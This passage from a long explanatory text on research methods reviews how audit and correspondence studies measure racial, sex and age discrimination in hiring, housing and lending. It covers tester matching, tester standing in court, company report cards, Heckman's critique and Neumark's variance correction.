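| Average X₂ | 20 | 30 |
| Average total | 60 | 60 |
| Average total when X₁ is 35 | 55 | 65 |

If researchers drew applicants at random from each group, the totals would be equal on average and the comparison would correctly measure γ. The last row assumes that X₁ and X₂ are unrelated within each group. Matching on X₁ then removes the Black applicants' advantage and keeps their disadvantage, so an employer with no prejudice appears to penalise them by 10 points.

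The result depends on the groups having different strengths. Let D₁ and D₂ be the Black average minus the white average on each trait, and suppose that within each group, people with one more point of X₁ have *b* more points of X₂ on average. The biases are

- random pairs: D₁ + D₂
- pairs matched on X₁: D₂ − *b*D₁

If Black applicants average 10 points less on X₁ and 5 less on X₂, random pairs have a bias of −15. Matching reduces it to −5 if the traits are unrelated, and to zero if *b* is 0.5. Matching would exaggerate discrimination more than random pairing only if *b* were below −1, meaning that X₂ fell by more than a point for each extra point of X₁. So matching usually helps when one group is behind on both traits. Neumark also considers positively related traits more realistic.

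Pager replies that researchers select their testers rather than drawing them at random from each group. A researcher who interviews dozens of people for each position is also an employer, and can notice the same subtle qualities that other employers do. She also recommends choosing Black testers who are slightly more appealing than their white partners, so that any mismatch tends to hide discrimination. These precautions answer much of the objection, though a researcher looking for reliable fieldworkers may value different qualities from a restaurant manager. Neither precaution deals with unseen traits that vary more widely in one group than in the other.

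The interpretation of an audit also depends on whether the employer sees X₂ or only guesses it. If a tester is slower in conversation and the employer responds to that, the audit's measure of discrimination wrongly includes that response. If the employer merely assumes that Black applicants are slower, the testers' race has changed the decision. This is statistical discrimination, and the measure should include it.

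Heckman also objected that two nearly identical applicants may force an employer to use race as a tie-breaker, even if race would rarely matter among ordinary applicants. This is a real concern when a study counts offers for a single vacancy, but less so when it counts callbacks because, as Pager notes, employers interview about eight people for each entry-level job and could easily call both testers.

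### Testers in court

Researchers usually send only one pair to each employer, so their audits cannot establish that a particular employer discriminates. To prove a case, lawyers send several pairs to the same firm. Testers who want to sue in federal court themselves need standing, which requires an injury of their own. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available, even though she had never intended to rent one.

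Testers' standing to sue has been less settled in employment. According to Neumark, a federal appeals court limited it for job testers in 1994, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission argued in 1996 that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 had removed the obstacle. A different appeals court later upheld job testers' right to sue.

*A Standoff* (Cole 2022) describes a conflict between *Havens* and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required a concrete harm beyond the violation of a statute. In 2023 a federal court in the Northern District of Indiana doubted that a housing tester could still meet that requirement. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Acheson v. Laufer*, but it found the case moot, and the National Fair Housing Alliance noted that this left *Havens* in place.

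## Sending fictitious applications

In a correspondence study, researchers invent job seekers, give them names that suggest a particular race or sex, apply to real vacancies and count the replies. Using written applications instead of testers removes the differences in testers' charm and expectations that complicate in-person audits.

### Building the applications

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers between October 2019 and April 2021. They started with the Fortune 500 and kept companies that regularly advertised entry-level jobs in many places and did so on a website their methods could handle. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, so that no single manager or town could dominate the result. They planned to send each vacancy eight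 applications, in pairs a day or two apart, and 87 percent of vacancies stayed open long enough to get all eight.

The researchers built each application from interchangeable parts. Each applicant had attended a high school near the job and had worked for two or three local employers in relevant roles, and half had a two-year college degree. The researchers varied the layouts and, where a company required a personality test, filled in answers that would pass.

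One application in each pair, chosen at random, received a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. More than 90 percent of the people with each first name were of the race it signalled. First names also signalled sex. Applicants had random birth dates that put their ages between 22 and 58, and some résumés listed an LGBTQ student club or the applicant's pronouns.

No two applicants to the same company shared a phone number or email address, so the researchers could trace every reply. They counted any attempt to contact the applicant by voicemail, email or text message within 30 days, except refusals, which they treated the same as silence. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) reviewed 306 experiments, about two-thirds of which used a narrower definition, counting only invitations to interview.

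### What random assignment secures

The two applications in a pair are not identical, since identical résumés would give the test away, and one of them may well be stronger. But chance decides which one gets the Black name, so the stronger résumé is equally likely to carry either. In the notation used earlier,

(Y(w), Y(b)) ⊥ Z

where Z is now the race that the name suggests. The difference in callback rates is therefore an unbiased estimate of E[Y(b) − Y(w)], the average effect of the name across the applications and vacancies in the study. A benchmark regression has to assume a similar independence after adjusting for recorded characteristics, whereas a correspondence study creates it.

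Random assignment balances the groups on average but not perfectly in every sample. In the experiment with 108 companies, 48.5 percent of applicants with Black names and 47.6 percent of those with white names had a college degree. Standard errors account for such chance differences, and this one hardly matters because having a degree had no detectable effect on replies.

Randomisation doesn't guarantee that a name signals only race, or that the result would be the same for more or less qualified applicants. Later sections cover both problems.

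### From newspaper advertisements to company websites

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this design standard with a 2004 study. They answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, and two with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. The white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, according to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a University of Chicago research brief. John Nunley and colleagues (2015) later used an online job board to apply for jobs aimed at recent college graduates.

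| Experiment | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap | White rate compared with Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.4% | 6.3% | 3.1 points | about 50% higher |
| Nunley and colleagues | 18.0% | 15.4% | 2.6 points | 17% higher |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 9% higher |

The gap in percentage points is only a third smaller in the last experiment than in the first, but the proportional gap is less than a fifth as large. The proportional gap is usually more informative for a job seeker. At the rates Bertrand and Mullainathan found, a white applicant needed about 11 applications per callback and a Black applicant about 16. In the experiment with large companies, both needed about four.

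The table can't show whether discrimination has declined, because the experiments covered different kinds of jobs and employers. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large companies may be less biased than smaller ones. Within their experiment, the gap was steady. Applications with white names did better in 12 of 13 months, although overall contact rates varied widely and the pandemic interrupted the study for several months.

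Applicants over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back than younger ones. Men and women did equally well on average.

### How much employers differ

The average gap of 2.1 points could arise because every company discriminates a little or because a few discriminate heavily. Looking at how much the estimated gaps vary between companies does not settle this, because they would vary by chance even if all companies behaved alike. The researchers therefore subtract the noise:

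variance of true gaps ≈ variance of estimated gaps − average squared standard error

If the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each had a standard error of 1.5 points, the true gaps would have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 1.5²) = 2 points.

Kline and colleagues estimate that the true standard deviation of the gap across companies is 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. They found no evidence that any company favoured Black applicants, although a bell-shaped distribution with this spread would imply that about one in seven did. They estimate that the distribution is lopsided, with mild discrimination at most companies and severe discrimination at a few. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

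These differences lasted over time and held across states, so they seem to come from the companies rather than from particular managers. Industry explained about half of the differences. The gap averaged 4 points among car dealers and car-service companies but only about 1 point among banks. It was smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory predicts, and much smaller where replies came from a central office. It varied little with the outside software that ran a company's hiring website, which suggests that automated screening was not the main cause in these years.

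The gap between men and women averaged zero across companies, but some companies preferred men and others preferred women, so the true gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Clothing shops favoured women by about 6 points, and two wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by more than 3.

### Evidence from four applications

If an employer calls back both white applicants and neither Black applicant, that is some evidence of discrimination, but an employer who ignores race will sometimes do the same by chance. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, showed that callback patterns across many vacancies can be used to estimate how likely discrimination is at any one of them.

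Suppose researchers send two white and two Black applications to each of many vacancies, and for 120 of these vacancies the employer calls back exactly two applicants. If an employer ignores race, each of the six possible pairs of applicants is equally likely to be called back.

| Applicants called back | Share expected if employers ignore race | Vacancies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | 1 in 6 | 50 |
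| One white, one Black | 4 in 6 | 60 |
| Both Black | 1 in 6 | 10 |

Employers who ignore race and call back two of four applicants, two Black and two white, should choose both Black applicants a sixth of the time. Only 10 of the 120 employers did so, so at most 60 ignored race. Those 60 would also have called back just the two white applicants about 10 times. Since 50 employers called back just the white applicants, at least 40 of them must have discriminated, and the chance that any one of the 50 did is at least 80 percent. The calculation leaves aside sampling error and assumes that an employer's response to one application doesn't depend on the others.

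Using a more elaborate version of this reasoning, Kline and Walters estimated in their 2020 working paper that at least 72 percent of such vacancies in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data involved discrimination, and at least 85 percent in Nunley's. These minimums are estimates, and when Kline and Walters fitted a simpler model to Nunley's data, with one type of employer that discriminates and one that does not, they got 62 percent. Four applications can justify an investigation but fall well short of proving discrimination.

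In the simpler model, about 17 percent of employers discriminated, most of them severely. Kline and Walters calculated the results for a regulator that sends ten applications to each vacancy and investigates only when the chance of discrimination exceeds 80 percent. Out of 1,000 vacancies, it would catch about 13 of the 170 where the employer discriminated and wrongly investigate fewer than two of the others. With four applications per vacancy, it would catch almost none.

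They also reanalysed an experiment in Mexico City that had sent eight applications to each of 802 vacancies. The callback rate was about 3 percentage points higher for women than for men. Yet employers discriminated against women in at least 9 percent of vacancies and against men in at least 19 percent.

### Naming companies

Estimating an average gap is much easier than identifying which companies are responsible for it. With 83,000 applications, the average gap of 2.1 points had a standard error of only 0.17. Each company received at most about 1,000 applications, so its estimate was typically about ten times less precise. The largest of 108 noisy estimates also tend to exaggerate the true gaps. One car-related company had an estimated gap of 7.9 points, but the researchers' best guess was 5.0 after allowing for this exaggeration.

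Testing each company separately creates another problem. A test at the 5 percent level would wrongly flag about five companies out of 108 even if none of them discriminated. Kline and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged companies that do not discriminate. If researchers flag every company with a *p*-value below some cutoff *p*, the rate is

*p* × π₀ / share of companies flagged

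where π₀ is the share of all companies that do not discriminate. Nobody knows π₀, but the large *p*-values put a ceiling on it. Companies that do not discriminate should have *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45 percent of them should be above 0.55. If none of the 108 companies discriminated, about 49 would be above that level. Only 19 were, so π₀ is at most about 19/49, or 0.39.

A cutoff of about 0.026 flagged 23 companies. The expected number of false positives is 108 × 0.39 × 0.026, or about one, which makes the false discovery rate just under 5 percent. These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

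The researchers tested only for discrimination against Black applicants. When they allowed for discrimination in either direction, only eight companies qualified for the list. The one-sided test is reasonable given that they found no sign of companies favouring Black names, but some companies are on the list only because of that choice. The 5 percent rate describes the list as a whole, and the companies that only just qualified are more likely than the rest to be there by mistake.

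The 2022 article did not name the companies, but *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named 97 of them and graded each by its proportional gap. The average gap and the typical standard error were both about 10 percent. The estimates for 21 companies favoured Black names, which the researchers think was probably due to chance.

Ranking all 97 companies from best to worst would put about 27 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with half for guessing. The researchers instead required roughly 80 percent confidence before grading one company above another. This produced three grades and reduced the expected share of misordered pairs to 3.9 percent, mainly because most pairs are tied on the same grade. Two companies, Genuine Parts (which runs Napa Auto) and AutoNation, received the worst grade, with an average gap of 24 percent. Fourteen received the best grade,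 with an average gap of 3 percent, and the other 81 were in the middle.

A second version of the report card also takes account of each company's industry. It should be more accurate on average, but Kline and colleagues acknowledge that it may misjudge companies that are unusual for their industry. Disney's estimate favoured Black names by about 12 percent, with a standard error of 24 points, but Disney received the worst grade because its sampled vacancies were mostly in shops and other retailers in its category had large gaps. The method judges a company partly by its industry, much as Phelps's employer judges an applicant partly by their group. Kline and colleagues also say that their estimates are not a legal finding against any company, though regulators could use them to decide which companies to investigate.

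### Other attributes, countries and decades

Lippens and colleagues combined the results of experiments published between 2005 and 2020, with more than 900,000 applications in all. They measured how much less often a disadvantaged group received a positive reply than its comparison group.

| Attribute | Fewer positive replies | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 44% | 10% to 65% |
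| Older age | 40% | 31% to 48% |
| Less attractive appearance | 37% | 16% to 53% |
| Race or national origin | 34% | 30% to 37% |
| Less wealth | 12% | 4% to 19% |

The interval for disability is so wide that its top ranking means little. The figure for race and national origin also combines quite different groups. Applicants with Arab, North African or Middle Eastern names received 46 percent fewer positive replies, and Black applicants 36 percent fewer.

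Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, also found no overall penalty for women across 37 US studies with 243,202 applications, but they found important differences between types of occupation. A meta-analysis by Michael Schaerer and colleagues, described in the PsyPost article *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*, found that bias against women fell over the years while bias against men stayed the same.

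Racial discrimination has been more persistent. Lincoln Quillian and John Lee analysed 90 studies covering 174,000 applications in Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Discrimination has changed little since the 1990s in most of these countries, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023). It fell from a very high level in France and appears to have risen in the Netherlands.

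Lippens and colleagues, by contrast, found that ethnic discrimination in Europe had decreased significantly. They compared experiments that ended by 2010 with later ones across the whole region, so the decrease could reflect a change in which countries and minorities researchers studied, rather than in employers' behaviour. Quillian and Lee's separate estimates for each country are better evidence of how discrimination has changed.

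The state of the economy also complicates such comparisons. Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, reanalysed experiments with more than 1.4 million applications and found that discrimination rises when unemployment is high. If one experiment takes place during a recession and the next during a boom, a drop in discrimination could therefore be mistaken for lasting progress.

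The method also works for rented housing. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment*, compared hiring and renting using 2,928 results from 2000 to 2024. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15 percent greater in hiring, while discrimination against people from disadvantaged backgrounds was about 43 percent greater in renting. They suggest that landlords treat a poor background as a sign that a tenant may fall behind on rent, which would be statistical discrimination, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

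### Writing to lenders

Correspondence studies of credit are rarer. A full loan application normally involves a credit check on a real person, and lying on an application to influence a federally insured bank is a crime in the United States. Researchers therefore usually send lenders an enquiry rather than a full application.

Andrew Hanson and colleagues (2016) emailed US mortgage loan officers to ask about loans, varying the race suggested by the sender's name and the credit score mentioned in the message. The net difference in replies was 1.8 percentage points in favour of white senders. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply as much as a credit score 71 points lower. Loan officers also gave white senders more details and were more likely to follow up with them.

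Like paired visits to banks, these emails test how lenders treat people before they apply, which loan records don't show. The result is compatible with the small unexplained gaps in refusals that Bhutta and colleagues found, since a lender could treat completed applications fairly while its loan officers discourage some people from applying. However, an ignored email is a minor obstacle if the borrower can easily write to another lender.

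To study the lending decision itself, Michelle Brock and Ralph De Haas (2023) asked 334 loan officers in Turkey to review real past applications from small businesses, with the applicant's sex assigned at random. The officers approved women and men equally often, but were about a quarter more likely to demand a guarantor when the applicant appeared to be a woman. A study that recorded only approvals would have missed this. However, unlike recipients of fictitious emails, the officers knew they were taking part in research.

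### Unseen jobs and suspicious employers

A callback is only the first step towards a job, and the audits by Bendick and colleagues showed how much of the racial gap can arise later. But the gap in offers could also be smaller than the callback gap, because an employer who interviews fewer Black applicants might hire a larger share of those it interviews.

Fictitious applicants can also apply only for advertised jobs, so the method misses any discrimination in hiring through personal contacts. Kline and colleagues studied only entry-level jobs at very large companies with accessible websites. Heckman's objection that experiments measure discrimination at the average employer, not the marginal one, applies here too.

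Employers may also realize that the applications are fake. If they then reply to none of the applicants, the callback gap shrinks and the study understates discrimination. Kline and Walters looked for signs of this in the Mexican experiment, where an employer would have had more reason to be suspicious by the eighth application than by the first. The callback rate was 1.1 percentage points higher for the first four applications than for the last four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

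They also used Nunley's data to check whether fictitious applicants affected one another's chances, as they would if employers filled their interview slots with the first good candidates. Changing the other three applicants from all white to all Black lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by an estimated 1.9 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so the study found no clear interference but could not rule out an effect larger than the racial gap.

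## Why identical applications can still give a wrong answer

Written applications remove the differences between testers, but in 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to identical applications. An application shows only some of what an employer cares about. If employers think the unseen traits of white applicants vary more than those of Black applicants, they may call the two groups back at different rates even if they dislike neither group and expect the same average from both. According to Neumark, researchers had ignored the problem for nearly two decades when he proposed a correction in 2012.

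### Equal averages and unequal spreads

Suppose an employer adds the quality of an application to the applicant's unseen traits and calls back anyone whose total is above 1. Every application in the study has a quality of 0. Unseen traits average 0 in both groups and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.2 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants.

An applicant then needs unseen traits worth more than 1 to get a callback. That is 0.83 standard deviations above average for a white applicant and 1 standard deviation above average for a Black applicant, so 20.2 percent of white applicants and 15.9 percent of Black applicants get a callback. If the applications instead have a quality of 2, only applicants with unseen traits below −1 don't get a callback, and a larger share of white applicants than Black applicants fall below that level.

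| Quality of the applications | White callbacks | Black callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 84.1% |

The employer applies the same bar throughout, yet a researcher would find discrimination against Black applicants, none at all, or discrimination against white applicants, depending on the quality chosen. Researchers call this choice the standardisation level. In general, the two callback rates are

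Pr(callback | Black) = Φ[(βX + γ − c) / σ_B]

Pr(callback | white) = Φ[(βX − c) / σ_W]

where X is the quality of the application, β is the value the employer puts on it, c is the bar, σ is the spread of unseen traits in each group, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a number. As in the section on testers, a negative γ represents discrimination. Here it also includes the effect of any belief that Black applicants' unseen traits are worse on average. The two rates can differ when γ is 0 because σ_B and σ_W differ.

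Unequal spreads can also hide discrimination. Suppose the spread is 1 for white applicants and 1.2 for Black applicants, and the employer marks every Black applicant down by 0.2. With applications of quality 0, white applicants must be 1 above average to get a callback, and Black applicants must be 1.2 above average. Each is one standard deviation for that group, so both groups get callbacks 15.9 percent of the time.

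The formulas depend on the applications' quality relative to the employer's bar, which researchers can infer from the callback rate. If employers call back fewer than half of the white applicants, the applications must be below the bar. Callback rates are this low in nearly all hiring experiments, so if the model is right, the group with the wider spread of unobserved quality usually has the advantage. Neumark argues that researchers cannot tell whether their applications are of high or low quality because they don't know who else is applying, but they don't need to know that to infer quality relative to the bar.

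Heckman used the argument against the early hiring audits. In Washington, employers offered the job only to the white tester in 19.1 percent of audits and only to the Black tester in 5.8 percent. In a similar study in Denver, the figures were 4.8 and 8.3 percent. He wrote that "only a zealot" could see pervasive discrimination in such data, and suggested that the pattern might reflect the standardisation level. That level alone cannot explain why the results favoured white testers in Washington and Black testers in Denver, since testers of both races received offers in well under half of the audits in each city. The relative spreads would also have to differ between the cities. Chance is a simpler explanation for Denver, where only the Black tester received an offer in 12 audits and only the white tester in 7.

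### What a second level of quality reveals

A study that sends applications of only one quality cannot separate γ from a difference in spreads. The callback rates of 20.2 and 15.9 percent would also arise if both groups had a spread of 1.2 and the employer marked Black applicants down by 0.2.

Neumark solves this by varying the applicants' qualifications. Better qualifications matter less for a group whose unseen traits vary more, because more of the outcome depends on those traits. To compare the groups, a researcher converts each callback rate into the matching point on the standard bell curve, which is the number inside Φ.

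| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 0 | −0.833 | −1 |
| Quality 0.5 | −0.417 | −0.5 |
| Change | 0.417 | 0.5 |

The same improvement moved white applicants only 0.833 times as far (0.417 ÷ 0.5), so the Black spread must be 0.833 times the white spread, which matches the true ratio of 1 ÷ 1.2. Multiplying the Black figure for quality 0 by this ratio gives −0.833, the same as the white figure. No gap remains to attribute to discrimination, so γ is 0.

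If the spreads had been equal and the employer had marked Black applicants down by 0.2, the Black callback rate at quality 0.5 would have been 28.0 percent instead of 30.9 percent. The correction depends entirely on distinguishing between such figures, which takes a lot of data. With 1,000 applications from each group at each quality, the corrected gap in this example would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the simple difference in callback rates.

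In practice, researchers fit both groups together in a heteroskedastic probit, a model for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the spread to vary:

Pr(callback) = Φ[(−c + βX + γR) / exp(ωR)]

R is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. The researcher sets the spread of unseen traits among white applicants to 1, because the units of those traits cannot be determined from callbacks. Then exp(ω) is the ratio of the Black spread to the white one. The researcher splits the overall callback gap into a level effect, which comes from γ, and a variance effect, which comes from ω. Neumark counts only the level effect as discrimination.

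He applied this correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, which had deliberately used stronger and weaker résumés. The ordinary estimate was a gap of 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. The corrected estimates ranged from 5.4 to 8.6 points, with standard errors of about 4. The spread appeared to be 15 to 37 percent wider for Black applicants, which would have helped them and hidden some of the discrimination, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The original study may therefore have understated discrimination, but the corrected estimates are too imprecise to establish this.

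### Whether employers value qualifications equally

The correction assumes that β, the weight employers give to qualifications, is the same for both groups. If employers give a Black applicant less credit for the same degree, qualifications will affect Black applicants' callback rates less, and a researcher will mistake this weaker effect for a wider spread in Black applicants' unobserved characteristics.

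In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white applicants but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants. The smaller gain could arise because unobserved characteristics vary more among Black applicants. Taken alone, these figures would imply a spread about three times that among white applicants, far more than Neumark estimated from all the résumé characteristics. The smaller gain could also arise because employers discounted Black applicants' credentials, which would itself be discrimination.

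If a study varies several qualifications, researchers can partly test the assumption. Suppose a degree moves Black applicants 0.8 times as far along the bell curve as white applicants. If only the spreads differ, academic honours and computer skills should also move them 0.8 times as far. Neumark's data were consistent with equal ratios. However, the ratios would also be equal if employers discounted all of Black applicants' qualifications by the same proportion. Neumark considers that unlikely when there are many qualifications, but employers who distrust Black applicants' résumés in general might do this. Similarly, the employer in Aigner and Cain's model gives test scores less weight for a group whose scores the employer finds less reliable.

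In Neumark's simulations, a false assumption about β exaggerated discrimination where it existed but never made it appear where there was none. Those simulations set the bar at the average of the unseen traits, and he notes that the effects are less clear when the bar is elsewhere. Suppose the bar is 1, the unseen traits have a spread of 1 in both groups, there is no markdown, and qualifications count 10 percent more for white applicants. A researcher who sends applications of quality 0 and 0.5 would estimate a discriminatory gap of about 2 percentage points at quality 0, even though callback rates there are equal.

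### Ten experiments reanalysed

*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten existing studies of race, ethnicity or sexual orientation that had suitable data. Six of them concerned jobs, and all 13 of their estimates originally showed significant discrimination. The table gives each group's callback gap in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. A negative number means fewer callbacks than the comparison group.

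| Country and group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Turkish (any callback) | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) |
| Belgium, Turkish (immediate interview) | −5.6 (2.6) | +7.3 (8.7) |
| Sweden, Middle Eastern | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) |
| Cyprus, gay men | −41.0 (1.0) | −47.6 (2.9) |
| Cyprus, lesbians | −41.1 (1.1) | −49.9 (1.6) |
| Malaysia, Malay compared with Chinese | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) |
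| Canada, Chinese | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) |
| Canada, Indian | −5.6 (0.7) | −10.1 (4.1) |
| Canada, Chinese with English first name | −6.3 (0.8) | −2.9 (5.4) |
| Canada, Pakistani | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) |
| Canada, Greek | −3.5 (1.7) | −16.9 (20.8) |
| Canada, British | −3.1 (1.1) | +3.1 (4.5) |
| United States, Black | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) |

Six estimates still showed discrimination, though the US estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. The other seven fell towards zero, lost significance or changed sign. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems.

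The table supports only the weaker conclusion that these seven estimates have become uncertain. The Pakistani and Greek gaps grew after the correction and lost significance only because their standard errors grew much more. Neumark and Rich acknowledge this trade-off between bias and precision. When they tested directly for a difference in spreads, they found a significant one for only three of the 13 estimates, two of which came from the same 736 Belgian applications.

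The third was the Malaysian result, the only one to become significant in the opposite direction. It implies that the unseen traits of Chinese applicants vary about nine times as much as those of Malay applicants, which is hard to believe. Employers may instead have valued the two groups' qualifications differently, for example because Malaysia has affirmative action for Malays in public education. The test of equal ratios did not detect a problem, but it can't detect one if employers discount all of one group's qualifications by the same proportion.

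The correction also gives little reason to think that hiring experiments usually exaggerate discrimination. In about half of the estimates, the minority group had the wider spread, which would make a study understate discrimination at ordinary callback rates.

The results of the four housing studies held up better. All seven estimates, which covered Arab or Muslim applicants in Sweden, Moroccans in Spain and Black applicants in the United States, remained significant. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords care mainly about ability to pay, which applicants can convey in a short message, whereas employers care about many things that an application leaves out.

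The response rates are another possible explanation. Landlords replied positively to between 39 and 59 percent of majority applicants, and near 50 percent a difference in spreads has almost no effect. The correction made more difference to offers of an immediate showing in the two Swedish studies, where the majority rates were only 25 and 27 percent. It increased one gap from 9.1 to 14.6 points and reduced the other from 11.0 to 7.4. Experimenters could therefore reduce the problem by choosing applications that employers or landlords accept about half the time, if they can do so without making the applicants look overqualified.

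### Studies with variation in quality

Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth (2013), in *Artifactual Evidence of Discrimination in Correspondence Studies?*, compared Swedish experiments that gave employers different amounts of information. In the most detailed one, with 5,657 applications, Arabic names reduced the chance of an interview invitation by 9.4 percentage points, and the correction hardly changed this estimate. Experiments with less detailed applications found a gap of 12.8 points, which the correction brought close to the result from the detailed experiment.

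This agreement is some of the best evidence that the correction works, but the less detailed experiments varied only overall quality, so Carlsson and colleagues could not use them to test the assumption about β. They also found that women's invitation rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than men's, and that under the correction, a wider spread among women accounted for the whole advantage. The estimated 13 percent difference in spreads was not statistically significant, so the data do not rule out a real preference for women.

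Neumark, Burn and Button designed their 2016 study, *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, to allow for the correction. They sent about 7,000 applications from men aged 29 to 31 or 64 to 66 for jobs in retail, security and cleaning. Stronger applicants had five of seven possible advantages, such as a degree, fluent Spanish or a résumé without typing errors.

| Job | Gap for older men before correction | Gap for older men after correction |
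|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | −4.4 (1.2) | −0.5 (3.9) |
| Security guard | −2.8 (1.7) | −5.8 (3.0) |
| Janitor | −3.2 (3.7) | −8.4 (9.4) |

Neumark and colleagues say that the evidence of discrimination in retail disappears completely, but the corrected retail estimate is compatible with anything from a penalty of about 8 points to an advantage of about 7. The correction can estimate spreads only from qualifications that employers respond to, and the added skills had little effect on retail callbacks. The security result became stronger, though it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

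*Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, the full study by Neumark, Burn and Button, used more than 40,000 applications and found robust evidence of discrimination against older women and considerably less against older men. Other researchers who used the correction have mostly reported small changes, according to Neumark and Rich. In three Belgian studies, for instance, the results for sexual orientation and disability barely changed, but an estimate of sex discrimination in jobs that would be a promotion shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Nunley and colleagues found signs that their original estimate understated discrimination against Black graduates, but the corrected estimate was not significant.

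### Whether acting on a group's spread is discrimination

Neumark does not count the variance effect as discrimination, for two reasons. As far as he knows, legal scholars have not treated assumptions about a group's variance as discriminatory. He also thinks the effect is an artefact of sending applicants of nearly the same quality and would not carry over to real applicants.

The legal argument is doubtful for written applications. A fictitious applicant has no unseen traits, so any guess the employer makes about them must come from the applicant's group. In the first example, a white applicant of quality 0 has a 20.2 percent chance of clearing the bar and a Black applicant has a 15.9 percent chance. An employer who called back anyone with at least an 18 percent chance would call back all of these white applicants and none of the Black ones. Changing the name would change the decision,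 which is disparate treatment. Neumark and Rich themselves quote a US regulation under which employers must not judge people by "characteristics generally attributed to the group", and the spread of a group's unseen traits seems to be such a characteristic.

This example also shows a weakness in the correction. If every employer behaved this way, each would treat identical applications alike, and callback rates would be 0 or 100 percent. To explain the rates researchers observe, Neumark suggests that employers may make random guesses about unseen traits, and that these guesses vary more for the group with the wider spread. Under that assumption, his formulas hold. Carlsson and colleagues suggest instead that employers have different bars. But if employers with different bars all require the same minimum chance of success, better qualifications move both groups equally far along the bell curve.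 A researcher using the correction would then find equal spreads and count the entire gap as discrimination.

The effect is only partly an artefact. Among real applicants, whose quality varies widely, a wide spread helps those below the bar and hurts those above it. These effects would cancel out if applicants were centred on the bar, but most applicants for most jobs are rejected. If the quality of real applicants in the example follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, employers with a bar of 1 will call back 26.1 percent of white applicants and 24.0 percent of Black applicants. This gap is about half as large as in the experiment with applications of quality 0.

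The simple callback gap is therefore still the right measure of whether employers treat a Black name worse than a white one on the same application, though only for applications of the quality the study used. The correction is for the narrower question of whether employers mark Black applicants down or expect less of them on average, and it usually requires far more applications.

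## What a racial name signals, and which effect of race it measures

A correspondence study measures how employers respond to a name. To interpret the result as an effect of race, a researcher has to know what employers infer from the name besides race, and decide whether those inferences bias the estimate or are part of what race is.

### What people infer from a name

Researchers usually take names from birth records. Bertrand and Mullainathan used records of Massachusetts births between 1974 and 1979 to choose names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other (*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, 2013). Parents who pick such names may not be typical of their group. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt (2004) studied more than 16 million Californian births from 1961 to 2000 and found that a distinctively Black name was a strong sign of a poorer background among Black people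 born in the later decades.

Employers may not know this, so other researchers have asked people what they infer from names. In three surveys in 2021, about 4,000 US residents judged names from a list of 600. On average, they thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names, and that those with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) examined the problem in five studies. The class signal is common but not universal. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a human panel judged Black names to be lower in status 56 percent of the time.

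Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and sex, so two experiments that use "Black names" may be testing different things. In Johfre's study of 228 names, most strongly signalled age, and people were much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black.

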